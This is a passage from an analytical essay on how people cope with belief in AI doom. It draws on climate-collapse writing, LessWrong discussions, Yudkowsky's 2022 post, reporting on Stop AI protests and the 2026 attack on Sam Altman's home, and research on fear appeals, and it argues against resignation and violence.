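Some writers on climate change had already treated civilisation as a dying patient. In a 2013 essay, which he expanded into *Learning to Die in the Anthropocene* (2015), Roy Scranton described how he coped as an American soldier in Iraq. Each morning he imagined his own death in detail, then told himself that he was already dead and only had to help everyone else get back alive. He thought people should learn to see their civilisation as already dead too, so that they could adapt to what came next.

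Scranton's exercise resembles Soares's advice to panic once and get it over with, but its purpose depended on other soldiers surviving. The exercise also works for climate change, because even a terrible collapse would leave survivors who needed food, medicine and some memory of how to live together. It doesn't work for extinction, which nobody can adapt to.

Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, published "Deep Adaptation" in 2018. He argued that climate change would inevitably cause society to collapse in the near term, and asked readers what they wanted to keep, what they should give up and what older ways of living they could restore. Reviewers for an academic journal had asked for major changes, so he released the paper through his university instead. It reached hundreds of thousands of readers and inspired a movement.

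In 2020 Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt published a long rebuttal arguing that Bendell had misread or exaggerated the science on Arctic ice and methane, and that he had no good evidence that collapse was inevitable. The climate scientist Michael Mann also rejected the premise, and warned that this kind of fatalism leads to the same inaction as denying climate change. Bendell revised the paper that year to present the inevitability of collapse as his belief, but he didn't withdraw the claim. He had never opposed cutting emissions, but a reader who thinks collapse is certain has less reason to support cuts.

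Others still recommend acceptance. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2026), in *Embracing Apocalypse*, suggests it may be our most necessary adaptation to a world in crisis, and the Post-doom website has promoted one participant's list of 15 benefits of accepting collapse. These accounts come from people acceptance helped, so they can't show how often it leads people to withdraw. They also aren't evidence about whether collapse is coming, since accepting a false prognosis can bring someone peace as easily as accepting a true one.

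Bendell's critics could check his claims against measurements of ice, methane and temperature. Nobody can check a p(doom) that way, so the pessimists are harder to refute, but that doesn't make them more likely to be right. Ruby has some protection against Bendell's mistake because he accepts only his feelings and doesn't treat the outcome as settled. If he is wrong about AI, he will have gone through some distress he could have avoided, but he won't have stopped trying to prevent a catastrophe that was still preventable.

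## Resignation, withdrawal and desperate acts

People who accept AI doom must decide how to live, as Bendell's readers did once they had accepted collapse. Some stop trying because they think nothing helps. Others withdraw by living only for the present or leaving the field. A few turn to desperate acts because they think anything is allowed when everyone is about to die.

### Resignation

Resignation comes from fatalism, the belief that the outcome is settled whatever anyone does. People usually reach it through a small error in reasoning, going from "we will very probably fail" to "we will fail", or from "my work won't be enough" to "my work makes no difference". If the chance of doom is 99%, this error ignores the 1% that people could still affect.

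Cicero recorded an ancient argument for resignation, called the idle argument. Whether you are fated to recover from an illness or to die of it, calling a doctor won't change the outcome, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that some events are fated together, so a patient may be fated to recover by calling the doctor. Likewise, whatever happens with AI will happen through what researchers, companies and governments do. A 99% forecast of failure is already based on the assumption that some of them will keep trying, and if they stop because of the forecast, the chance of failure rises.

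The 2022 post gives an example of fatalists who aren't sad: managers who ignore a warning about their AI system, partly because if the gloomy prophecies are true, nobody can do anything about it anyway. Fatalism gives people who are building the dangerous system an excuse not to stop.

Resignation looks different in people who have worked hard for a cause. In a comment on the 2022 post, a member of the climate protest group Scientist Rebellion wrote that depression had paralysed so many activists that it became a main threat to their work. They began to treat mental health as a problem they could solve, and asked each other which activities had energised or harmed them. The commenter said this was working and that people didn't need optimism to keep acting. This is one activist's account, but it fits the research on learned helplessness, which suggests giving discouraged people tasks where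 they can see their effort having an effect.

### Withdrawal

A person can withdraw without being a fatalist. She may think that work on AI risk helps a little but prefer to spend her last few years on something else. She believes that little time is left, and her mistake is to plan as though the later years certainly won't come. This is the reverse of a convenient assumption, because she ignores the worlds where she survives.

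Someone advised one of Ruby's readers to quit work and enjoy the sunshine, which is the same mistake if it was meant for everyone. A reader of the 2022 post was more careful, saying that the thought that they, their family and any future children might die soon made them more interested in preventing it. They would "go into art or something" only if the chance of success were literally zero.

Living more for the present can be sensible, though. Another commenter compared doom to a meteor that will arrive in a known number of days. Depending on the person and the time left, it might be rational to work on a defence, dig a shelter or throw a party. Someone who expects ten more years has a good reason to visit old friends soon, or to leave a job they only put up with for the pension. Yudkowsky worked less after he burned out.

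Too much devotion can also lead people to withdraw. One LessWrong writer described what happens when people ignore every future in which they lose and live only for the ones they might win. This works in a game, because the player goes home afterwards to friends and music, but people whose whole life is the game have nothing else to return to, and there are fewer futures worth thinking about each year. The writer had watched some people respond by playing harder, others by deciding that alignment was easy, and others by walking away, and didn't try to talk anyone out of leaving.

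How much a person loses by withdrawing depends on whether the forecast is right. Suppose a 30-year-old who puts doom at 90% stops saving $6,000 a year for ten years. At a 4% return after inflation, that money would have been worth about $192,000 when she turned 65. If she has a 10% chance of living to use it, she gives up $19,000 on average for $60,000 to spend now. She should still have kept saving if a dollar at 65 would be worth more than about three times what it is worth to her today, which is possible because she would be short of money by then. If the risk is nearer 5%, as the median AI researcher estimates, she gives up about $182,000 on average for the same $60,000.

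Some choices are harder to undo than others. Someone who stops saving can start again at 40, and a student who leaves university can usually go back, though both will be worse off for the delay. A woman who decides at 36 to postpone having children until the danger is clearer may find at 44 that it is too late. Ruby puts the probability of doom at 90–95% but still became a father. Since experts disagree so much about the odds, it makes sense to be most reluctant about choices that can't be reversed. It also helps to ask whether a decision would still look acceptable in 2045 if the world were carrying on as usual.

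Withdrawal also harms others, because if the people who think the danger is greatest leave the field, the people who think it is smallest will make more of the decisions. This doesn't apply to everyone who leaves a company. Jacob Coxon's public warning as he left Anthropic may have done more to reduce the risk than staying would have.

### The case against desperate acts

People who turn to desperate action usually believe the stakes are so high that ordinary limits no longer apply. Their mistake is to assume that because preventing a catastrophe would be worth almost anything, a desperate act would help prevent it.

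In the second half of the 2022 post, Yudkowsky first considers whether to run through the streets wailing. He advises against it because it would teach the public to connect the truth about AI with people who can't control themselves. In answer to the fourth imagined question, he also rejects the opposite course, lying to keep everyone calm or to attract money, for three main reasons.

His first argument is that there is no reason to break a moral rule when the world will end regardless, even if people might debate breaking one that would really save the world. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes, and he concludes that he is a relatively safe person to be near when everything is going wrong.

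His second reason is that lies destroy trust that people may need later. If good people lie whenever the stakes seem high enough, nobody can learn anything from what they say. When an unexpected opening appears, they will have to persuade others to act quickly, and nobody will have a reason to believe them.

The third is about who finds such schemes convincing. Yudkowsky imagines asking people to rob a bank and give the money to the poor. Some immediately think of insurance costs, the chance of getting caught, and what would happen if everyone did the same, and they count these as consequences. Others consider only that the poor would have more money. They may feel that the robbery is wrong, but they think it is right if judged by its consequences. Yudkowsky tells the second group to stop calculating and trust their ordinary sense of right and wrong, because otherwise they will end up like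 film villains with a grand plan that the audience can see won't work.

His conclusion also holds for people with good judgment, which matters because hardly anyone will place themselves in the second group. Suppose one drastic scheme in a hundred would help, and a careful person judges any scheme correctly 90% of the time. Of 1,000 schemes, she will approve 9 of the 10 good ones and 99 of the 990 bad ones, so 11 of every 12 schemes she approves will be bad.

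### If a desperate act offered a tiny gain

The argument has a weak point, because it relies on Yudkowsky's explicit claim that no extreme, unethical action would really save the world. He doesn't promise to "play nice" if that turned out to be false, and the remark about price suggests that some price might be high enough.

One commenter argued that dignity exists only in human minds and that outcomes matter rather than effort. They thought people should break moral rules if doing so offered, say, one extra chance in 100,000 of survival, which is worth 83,000 lives in expectation. Anyone who accepts the expected-value case for working on AI risk at long odds can't dismiss that chance just because it is small.

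Yudkowsky had already said in the thread that he was much more cheerful about long shots that don't explode when they fail. When the commenter listed some ideas, including propaganda and setting back computer technology by several years, he asked whether the commenter expected to succeed and whether success would save the world. The commenter said the aim was to buy time for a miracle, but admitted the odds were low and that they weren't well calibrated on probabilities below 1%. Yudkowsky summed up the plan as doing the bad thing and then almost certainly dying anyway. He advised the commenter to exhale, step back, and avoid damaging the reputations of people gathering resources and watching for an opening.

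He answers that the damage falls on the worlds that might have survived. A simple calculation supports this. If humanity has a 1% chance of survival without the scheme, and the scheme discredits everyone else's efforts enough to reduce that chance by a thousandth of its value, the loss is one in 100,000, which cancels the whole gain. Nobody can estimate effects that small. Another commenter argued that people's judgements about such tiny gains are usually wrong, and that the supposed gain is often a loss.

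That is a strong reply to every scheme in the thread, but it is still a forecast, and someone who found a scheme with a larger, more certain gain would have to redo the calculation. One participant allowed for this, saying that making many lives worse might be worth considering if it secured humanity's whole future, but not if it gained three years. Another suspected that people who talk about "unintended consequences" are often just uncomfortable with breaking popular moral rules, and stop looking for further effects once they reach the answer they want. That suspicion seems fair, and anyone who would refuse whatever the calculation showed should say so and defend the refusal directly.

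### A rule that ignores the odds

The blogger thezvi believes that AI will probably kill everyone, but in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* he says that political violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". He also thinks it is ineffective.

Philosophers call this kind of rule a side constraint. It limits what a person may do in pursuit of a goal, however important the goal. On this view, an AI executive's right not to be attacked doesn't weaken when someone else's p(doom) rises from 10% to 90%, so the estimate is irrelevant to whether an attack is permissible.

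Another reason for the rule against violence is that people who disagree about the odds of catastrophe should all be able to accept it. If a sincere belief in catastrophe entitled people to use violence, it would entitle everyone with such a belief. Some people think that slowing AI would cause millions of deaths by delaying cures for disease, and they could use the same reasoning against safety researchers. This is plausible, since thezvi quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus as saying that an investor had called for violence against him.

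An absolute version of the rule forbids a wrong act even if it would certainly save 8.3 billion people, so many philosophers allow exceptions above some very high threshold. Such an exception would not apply here, because it would require near certainty that the act was necessary and would work, and the commenter was offering one chance in 100,000.

### Protest, threats and violence

Some activists have looked for a course between petitions and violence. One group, Stop AI, wants to end the development of superintelligence. According to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), it grew out of a meeting between two people interested in civil disobedience, which the larger group PauseAI doesn't allow. One of them, Guido Reichstadter, spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025, but the company didn't respond. For *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026)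 met a 22-year-old there on 2 December 2026, the tenth day of another hunger strike.

In February 2025, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, and other Stop AI members blocked the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. She went on trial the next year and planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm, as Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) explains. The defence is a legal version of the argument from high stakes, but it has conditions that desperate people tend to skip. In California, for example, the defendant must have had no adequate legal alternative, and the police had told the protesters they could continue on the pavement nearby. The jury rejected Kaufmyn's defence, and she began a seven-day sentence in August, IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) reports.

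Her protest was illegal but not desperate in the sense used here, because she hurt nobody, acted openly and accepted the punishment. It is less clear whether it helped. Stuart Russell, an eminent AI researcher, testified for the defence at her trial, but Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to attend her press conference on the first day.

The threats began to draw wider notice in late 2025. That November, OpenAI locked down its headquarters after a person once associated with Stop AI "expressed interest in causing physical harm" to employees, according to a New York Times report cited in Common Dreams' *Suspect Arrested After Molotov Cocktail Thrown at Home of OpenAI CEO* (2026). In December, a member of the group disappeared after San Francisco police warned that he might be a violent threat to the company. During her press conference, Kaufmyn used the livestream to ask him to get in touch.

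In the most serious case, prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old man from Texas of setting fire to a gate at Sam Altman's home on 10 April 2026 and then threatening people at OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was injured. He was carrying a document that discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction", according to the federal complaint quoted in KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The state charges include attempted murder, and he has pleaded not guilty.

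The FBI called the attack planned and targeted, but the suspect's public defender called it a "property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness, according to The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home*. His parents said that he had recently developed mental health problems and that they had been trying to get him treated. In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis during the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

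His essays still show how the desperate argument goes. In one, published before the attack and quoted in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), he says that a few men have already chosen to build dangerous AI, and asks whether "we just lay back and allow this thing to unfold". He then praises people who are willing to die, and to kill, for their ideas. His argument allows for only resignation or violence, and leaves out what most people who share his fear do.

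Other threats have less to do with extinction. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report based partly on police records, describes several against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. One man allegedly threatened the families of Anthropic's staff over what he claimed was a theft. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody reportedly fired shots into the house of an Indianapolis councillor and left a note opposing data centres (Duffy, 2026, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*). People who fear for their jobs or electricity bills can be angry enough to threaten somebody without having any view about extinction.

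### The dispute over blame

AI safety groups condemned the April attack at once. PauseAI said that the accused had joined its public chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other role in the group. Its moderators had warned him about one of the messages. Stop AI said that he had asked about discussing violence on its online forum, and that violence was wholly inconsistent with its values.

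Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, argued that irresponsible criticism of AI has real consequences. Some of the company's technical staff publicly disagreed, according to The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*. One of them, Wolfe, accepted that a few bad actors might have encouraged the violence, but objected to labeling all critics "doomers" and suggesting that they shouldn't express their concerns.

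Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* is a harsher critique. It asks what moral framework allows people who believe in an existential threat to do no more than write articles and give speeches. It argues that for a consistent utilitarian, a larger harm justifies a more extreme response, so the movement's condemnations are sincere but leave it in a "logical trap".

The trap also depends on the premise that violence would reduce the danger. A larger harm is a reason to do more of whatever prevents it, and attacks on executives give governments and the public a reason to distrust everyone who shares the attacker's fears. Dossier also says that no prominent pessimist has answered its question, although Yudkowsky tried to in 2022. Its criticism applies to people who rely only on Yudkowsky's answer, since they refrain from violence because they expect it to fail, but not to people who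 follow a rule like thezvi's. The article also says somebody targeted Altman's home twice in one weekend, but an OpenAI spokesperson said the second incident had no connection with Altman.

Critics have better evidence in Yudkowsky's 2023 *TIME* article, where he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states might enforce an international agreement, which private citizens have no authority to do. But a frightened reader might remember the airstrike and forget that it was meant as a way for states to enforce an agreement.

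It is hard to say how much such warnings contribute to violence. Almost everyone who has read warnings like the *TIME* article has hurt nobody. Company leaders have made similar statements, including Altman, who once described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", so if warnings of extinction are to blame, theirs are too. The warnings may still be harmful, since a message that reaches ten million people and moves only one of them to violence could lead to a death.

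Yudkowsky raised this problem four years before the attack, in the fifth of his imagined questions. The questioner says that some of Yudkowsky's self-proclaimed fans don't seem safe to be around, and asks whether it is wise to speak plainly when this may drive fools to desperation. Yudkowsky answers that he failed to teach those fans what he knows, and that he would have warned them not to try if he had understood this earlier. He still chose to speak plainly, accepting that some listeners would do unhelpful things.

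PauseAI adds that people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful outlet. That is plausible, but this case is weak evidence for it because the accused had access to such an outlet for about two years. Open discussion is safer if the people who publish frightening odds also say that violence is wrong whatever the odds. If they say only that violence would backfire, readers who think it would work are left with no reason to refrain.

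## The charge that public despair harmed readers

Violence is the harm that critics least often blame on essays about AI doom. They more often claim that public despair distresses readers, saps their motivation, teaches them to treat a guess as a certainty, and makes the cause look bad to outsiders. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, an essay may distress a reader who then does the best work of her life, or mislead readers without upsetting them.

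### Distress

In the comments on the 2022 post, someone seriously asked whether LessWrong readers could help with MIRI's new strategy in any way besides alignment research. One reader, who said the post had brought them to tears, suggested work on mental health. They guessed that the idea of doom badly hurts between 10% and 40% of AI researchers, and that better guidance would make the field more productive. They also noted that some people seem to cope well. The comment is good evidence of this reader's distress, but not of how common such distress is among researchers.

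Another commenter expected Yudkowsky's post to cause some people psychological harm, but still wanted it published because they valued honesty and a range of opinions. They only asked people to be realistic about the harm.

The effect of the post is hard to separate from the effect of the belief. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning, described similar distress in an essay two years earlier. Over 12 years she had talked to a few hundred people who were starting to take superintelligent AI seriously, a change she guessed is often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some agonised over buying a hot cocoa when the money might help prevent a catastrophe. Others couldn't enjoy the beach because they had gone there only to avoid burning out. Yudkowsky's post may have brought the idea to more people or made it more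 vivid, but people were already suffering in this way.

Some accounts are much worse. Valentine, a LessWrong writer who had been involved with CFAR, says that his fear of AI ended in a breakdown that brought him close to severe depression and suicide. One of his readers commented that the same spiral could have killed them and had killed others, but gave no cases, so nobody can check the claim from the comment. Anyone having suicidal thoughts needs help the same day from a crisis line, a doctor or somebody who can stay with them, and doesn't have to work out how likely an AI catastrophe is before getting it.

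Another reader came to the community at a bad time and suffered serious clinical distress that centered on its ideas. They didn't think the community had caused the distress, but they thought some of its ideas could set off a psychotic breakdown in someone already in agony. If so, an essay could seriously harm a few readers while doing little harm to most, and a survey that reported only the average reader's mood would miss this.

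### Why the comments can't show how common either effect is

The 2022 post drew more than 540 comments. They show that it distressed some readers and energised others, but not how many of each. Suppose it set 600 readers back for months and spurred another 600 to useful work. If 1% of the first group and 5% of the second left a comment, the thread would contain 6 sad comments and 30 determined ones. If the rates were reversed, it would contain 30 sad comments and 6 determined ones, and the post would look much more harmful.

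Replies to the post could understate or overstate how many readers it harmed. Someone in despair may leave and never come back, and admitting to having given up is awkward on a forum whose members admire resolve. But upset readers also have more reason to write than readers who were unaffected.

The post's votes are weak evidence of whether it harmed readers. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues said he had upvoted it mainly because he wanted people to talk candidly about how they see the world. He also thought it would help a minority of the people working on the problem. Another reader might have upvoted it for the sake of candour but felt much worse for having read it.

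### "Here's the exit"

In November 2022 Valentine published "Here's the exit", an essay for readers who wanted to stop being terrified. He argues that much of the fear did not begin with AI, though he says repeatedly that he isn't denying the danger from it. In his account, some people carry a pain they can't bear to feel, and thinking about doom distracts them from it, as drinking distracts an alcoholic. The distraction never deals with the cause, so they keep needing more of it. He calls this a game that runs on the body's fight-or-flight response, and thinks Yudkowsky's gloomy writing made the game more exciting, though he doubts that Yudkowsky intended this.

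As a test, Valentine suggests that if your body is preparing for an emergency but your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes, you aren't perceiving your situation accurately. He advises people to pause when thoughts about AI come up, notice for a few seconds what they feel in their body, and then carry on with what they were doing. He calls this getting sober, expects it to be slow, and thinks people can't meaningfully help with AI until they have done it.

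Several readers recognised themselves in Valentine's essay. One had spent a lot of time brooding over AI strategy as a form of escape, and said that learning to stop had been an important step towards making real progress on the problem. This reader credited the change more to finding friends and a sense of security that didn't depend on being the sort of person who broods over AI than to looking inward, and guessed that the essay would have scared them at the time.

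Others said the description didn't fit them at all. One had almost the opposite worry, that their lack of panic might mean they didn't really believe in the danger. To test this, they pictured the end of the world, and felt a calm sadness. Another reader would have found the essay very valuable if Valentine had written that some people fear AI for reasons unrelated to it, instead of writing that anyone stressed about it is hallucinating.

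The essay is also hard to argue with, which is a weakness. Valentine says the wish to hear about the real AI problem comes from the addiction, so an objection can look like a symptom. One critic pointed out that the same reasoning would work against anything a person cares about, including a baseball team.

The test also fails in some cases. A commenter imagined a person who is locked in a room and will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit combination, so trying all 100,000 possibilities at one per second would take nearly 28 hours. No particular minute matters, yet the person has good reason to hurry. Someone replied that a pounding heart wouldn't help, and that calm, determined work would open the door sooner. That is a good argument for calm, but it doesn't show that the frightened person has misperceived anything.

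An alignment researcher objected that people have done nearly all the good work in history while still struggling with their emotions, and that "heal first" can become a trap. Valentine answered that he meant only this one pattern, not every trauma, but he still saw basically no point in people working on AI risk until they had dealt with it. Another reader, who already limited how much they thought about AI and approved of paying attention to the body, felt awful and helpless just from skimming the essay. The essay was written to relieve fear, so this reaction is a reason to be careful about judging any essay by its worst effect on one reader.

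A more modest version of Valentine's idea is plausible. One commenter knew two people who had spiralled in a similar way about the environment. The commenter thought they really had an anxiety disorder or something like it, and that worrying about the planet let them see their misery as a sign of how much they cared. The 2022 post would have given people like this a subject for their distress rather than caused it, and without the post they might have found another subject. They need treatment for their anxiety, which isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

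### Motivation

The best evidence that gloomy talk reduced anyone's work is still Ladish's second-hand report that a leading researcher lost motivation. Ladish was fairly sure the effect was real but unsure how large it was. The researcher was reacting to Yudkowsky's constant gloomy talk, not just one essay. Ladish also thinks Yudkowsky is great at finding the flaws in people's plans and should keep doing it. Losing motivation for a plan that can't work does a researcher less harm than giving up on making plans.

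By contrast, the reader who decided to try to solve alignment because of the post set aside four days that April to see whether they could make progress. They planned to start by looking for a way to formalise human values. They lived in Europe, knew of no organisations there that did such work, and expected it to remain a hobby. Another reader said the post had persuaded them not to leave the problem to experts, and that they hadn't found it demotivating because Yudkowsky "is not a god".

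If the leading researcher lost a tenth of a year's work, that would be about five weeks, compared with four days for the newcomer. But newcomers occasionally become leading researchers, and nobody has tracked what these people did next.

Fear of AI can disrupt people's education and also lead them to work on AI safety. Forbes reported in August 2025 on students who had left Harvard and MIT because of this fear. One, who worried that she might not live to graduate, had gone to work for an AI safety non-profit. Whether her leaving counts as harm depends on how likely doom is and whether she would have been more useful with a degree.

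### Experiments on gloomy messages

Many climate researchers who have tested how readers respond to bad news start from a theory that the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. Witte argued that a frightening message makes people act if they also believe that some action would work and that they can take it. If they are frightened but see nothing useful to do, they try to control the fear instead of the danger, for example by avoiding the subject.

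This fits the testimony quite well. The reader who set aside four days had found something to try, while the reader in tears was replying to a question about what else anyone could do. Dignity points were meant to give people an achievable goal, but many readers took in only the claim, which Yudkowsky had put in the summary at the top, that survival was unattainable.

Frightening messages change attitudes modestly, especially if they come with advice on what to do, according to a meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues cited in Rode and Ditto (2021). Across more than 27,000 people, the average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a typical reader past about 61% of people who hadn't seen the message. But many such messages concern dangers like smoking, which a person can escape by quitting, while nobody can escape AI doom by changing their own habits.

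Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran the largest climate experiment, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or a control group, with nearly 5,000 people in each. One intervention presented alarming information to provoke negative emotions. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information, and effort on a tedious task that got real trees planted.

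| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Gain over control |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Making climate change feel close | 2.3% |
| Policy support | Writing a letter to a future generation | 2.6% |
| Sharing information | Provoking negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Planting trees | None | None |

Several interventions, including the alarming one, made people do less of the tedious task. Some participants may simply have been tired from the extra reading. The effects were also mostly limited to people who weren't sceptical about climate change to begin with.

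Alarm therefore helped most with the outcome that took the least effort. If AI risk is similar, gloomy essays will spread further than other essays without making readers work harder on the problem, so their popularity is poor evidence that they help. But the participants spent a few minutes reading frightening facts about the climate, and nobody told them that the fight was already lost. The experiment tested fear rather than despair, and most participants had no plans to work on the problem.

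*Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (2025) tested a similar set of messages against a control passage from *Great Expectations*. Messages that presented climate change as an immediate, local threat made people more willing to exert effort, as did messages that challenged their tendency to defend the existing system. A writer can make a danger feel close without claiming that it is certain.

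Jennifer Marlon and colleagues looked at despair more directly in 2019, using two national surveys of Americans from 2013. In the spring survey, 674 of 1,045 people accepted that global warming was happening, and the researchers asked them what made them hopeful or doubtful that humanity could reduce it. The most common kind of answer about hope, from 17% of those who gave one, was that nothing did. The researchers turned the answers into statements and put them to 1,310 people that autumn. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) gives examples:

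- **Constructive hope:** "humanity will rise to the occasion."
- **False hope:** nature will take care of the problem, so people needn't worry.
- **Constructive doubt:** most people are unwilling to take individual action.
- **Fatalistic doubt:** humans can't affect the climate because "you can't fight Mother Nature".

People with more constructive hope or more constructive doubt were more willing to take political action, such as signing petitions, and more supportive of climate policies. People with more false hope or fatalistic doubt were less willing to act and less supportive of the policies. Having both constructive hope and constructive doubt seemed especially motivating. This was a survey, so it can't show that the beliefs caused the willingness, and people don't always do what they say they will.

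The distinction is useful for judging essays about AI. "The companies probably won't stop in time" is constructive doubt, since they could stop, while "Nothing anyone does can matter" is fatalistic. Yudkowsky meant something closer to constructive doubt, but readers can easily take "from 0% to 0%" as fatalism.

Cheerful messages can backfire too. Marlon and colleagues recommend pointing to current efforts, because dwelling on past progress weakens some people's motivation. Grist cites a 2017 article's warning that emotions are not "simple levers" that a communicator can pull.

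In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments with 10,800 people in all, some of whom read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. The headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, although critics of the AI safety movement often say that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions, so their results can't settle whether such headlines cause lasting distress or make anyone work less.

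A commenter on Valentine's essay proposed a more direct test, in which one group would work on a research problem in "doom mode" and another in "sober mode". Assigning people to a state of terror would be difficult and wrong. A gentler version would give volunteers who had already asked to read about AI risk one of two essays with the same estimate and arguments, one written in despair and the other plainly. A month later, the researchers could ask the readers how they were sleeping and what work they had done.

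### False certainty

Yudkowsky opens the 2022 post by calling it "obvious" that humanity won't solve alignment. Readers of the post alone would have missed a comment in which one of his colleagues wrote that most people working full-time on alignment have a far lower p(doom), and that even the founders of such a messy, young field can easily be wrong.

In his last answers, Yudkowsky tells readers to work out for themselves what is true, but that is hard if he doesn't give them the means. A critic complained that in his best-known essays he asserts that nearly every likely design for advanced AI leads to doom, without setting out a full model of why. Readers who can't follow the steps from his premises to a 99% chance of doom can only accept or reject the number.

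Certainty can also spread socially. A commenter on Valentine's essay described friends who announced the end of the world whenever a new AI model came out, each implying that they were more worried because they were smarter. Another thought people on LessWrong were expecting advanced AI sooner and sooner without enough evidence. These are two people's impressions, and a group's estimates can also rise because the evidence has changed. It would be stronger evidence of social influence if members' estimates never fell after good news, or if they felt embarrassed to give a low one.

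Stating a p(doom) doesn't always make a person's view clearer. *Varieties of Doom* describes a decision to politely decline to give one in public, at least until its writer could explain several morally different kinds of doom. The first is a sense that the social world is ending, because machines might satisfy every human desire better than other people can. Someone who counts that as doom might sincerely say 80%, and a frightened reader might take it as an 80% chance of being killed. The writer gave up some influence by not giving a number, but openly declining to answer doesn't deceive anyone.

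### Damage to the cause

The commenter who predicted psychological harm also thought Yudkowsky was bad at public relations. The commenter's brother, whom they respected, had decided not to worry about AI because Yudkowsky seemed an alarmist and his community seemed like a cult. But the brother's main examples were that Yudkowsky had suppressed discussion of a strange thought experiment and had been secretive about a series of role-playing experiments. The commenter also knew of an influential person who had lost interest on hearing that the movement had links with the far right. Neither story has much to do with despair, though an alarming tone probably made the brother more willing to dismiss the rest.

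One person replied that without Yudkowsky far fewer people would believe in the problem. Another thought he was extremely good at getting attention and terrible at getting people to do what he wanted. The response to his *TIME* article supports the point about attention.

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, criticised the movement from outside in a 2016 talk called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". He disputed many of its premises and argued that, among other things, believing its arguments encourages grandiosity. His criticism applies most strongly to people who enjoy being among the few who can see the end coming. Yudkowsky also dislikes this attitude, though readers of the 2022 post may not have noticed.

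Confident predictions of doom also risk discrediting the people who make them. One commenter expected the first human-level AI to arrive some time before any system capable of killing everyone. If so, the public might decide that the pessimists had been wrong and stop listening while there was still useful work to do. Writers can reduce this risk by saying in advance which systems they think are dangerous and what they expect to see before those systems arrive. Yudkowsky later complained that people attributed claims to him that he hadn't made, but sweeping statements make that more likely.

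One commenter thought the obvious solution was to hire public relations professionals. Another answered that a community devoted to honesty couldn't tolerate them. MIRI chose candour, and its 2024 strategy statement describes honest communication as a good default that also helps bring its ideas into mainstream debate. A candid person can still explain themselves more clearly and avoid insulting people.

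### Honesty about the odds, and the choice of tone

The main argument for speaking openly is that adults are entitled to know. People decide whether to have children, what to study and how to vote partly based on what they think the future holds. An expert who hides a 90% risk estimate to spare readers' feelings partly makes those decisions for them.

Writers on climate have made the same argument. Dougald Hine, a co-founder of the Dark Mountain Project, compared the situation to a doctor with a dying patient. He thought it was time to stop promising that technology would save the patient and to help them face the prognosis. WBEZ's *Can Scaring Force Caring?* describes the backlash from others in the climate movement, who pointed to research in favour of hopeful messages. Hine wanted activists to have somewhere to talk about the anxiety and depression they had felt obliged to hide. His co-founder,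 Paul Kingsnorth, announced that he was withdrawing from campaigning altogether. Hine shared the prognosis but did not publicly draw that conclusion, and readers could also accept the prognosis without accepting the withdrawal.

Yudkowsky's other defence is that he had tried for years not to panic people, and it hadn't worked. That is a reason to stop keeping quiet, but it doesn't justify any particular way of speaking. He draws this distinction himself, advising people not to run through the streets wailing and, if they must have a breakdown, to have it in private or with a trusted friend. One disappointed commenter thought the 2022 post was partly therapy for Yudkowsky. If so, he had done in front of thousands of strangers something close to what he told others to do with a friend. But the post's definitions and practical advice suggest that he was trying to do more than relieve his own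 distress.

He also acknowledged, in the half-joking answer at the end, that you don't want to drop such a message on people suddenly. But readers have already seen the message by then, and the April Fools' answer left many of them unsure whether he had meant what he wrote.

The stakes do not excuse the harm. If a tiny improvement in humanity's chances outweighed any amount of distress to readers, it would also outweigh lying to them, a conclusion Yudkowsky rejects. Still, telling someone a painful truth is very different from deceiving them. A writer who takes both points seriously will publish the estimate in the least harmful way they can find.

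Compare two ways of reporting the same belief:

1. "It's obvious that we're all going to die, and nothing anyone is doing has a chance."
2. "I think there is about a 95% chance that AI kills everyone, mainly because nobody knows how to align a system much smarter than we are. Most researchers give lower numbers. Here is what would change my mind, and here is some work that I think would help."

The second version is equally pessimistic about the odds and leaves out only the suggestion that everyone sensible agrees and that effort is pointless, which the speaker may not believe. Some people will still say that it sounds too calm for a 95% chance of extinction, and that readers may doubt the speaker means it. Margaret Klein Salamon, who founded The Climate Mobilization, argues for telling "the whole, frightening truth" because it can transform people. Her advice is compatible with the second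 version, since a writer can say "I am frightened" without saying "it is hopeless".

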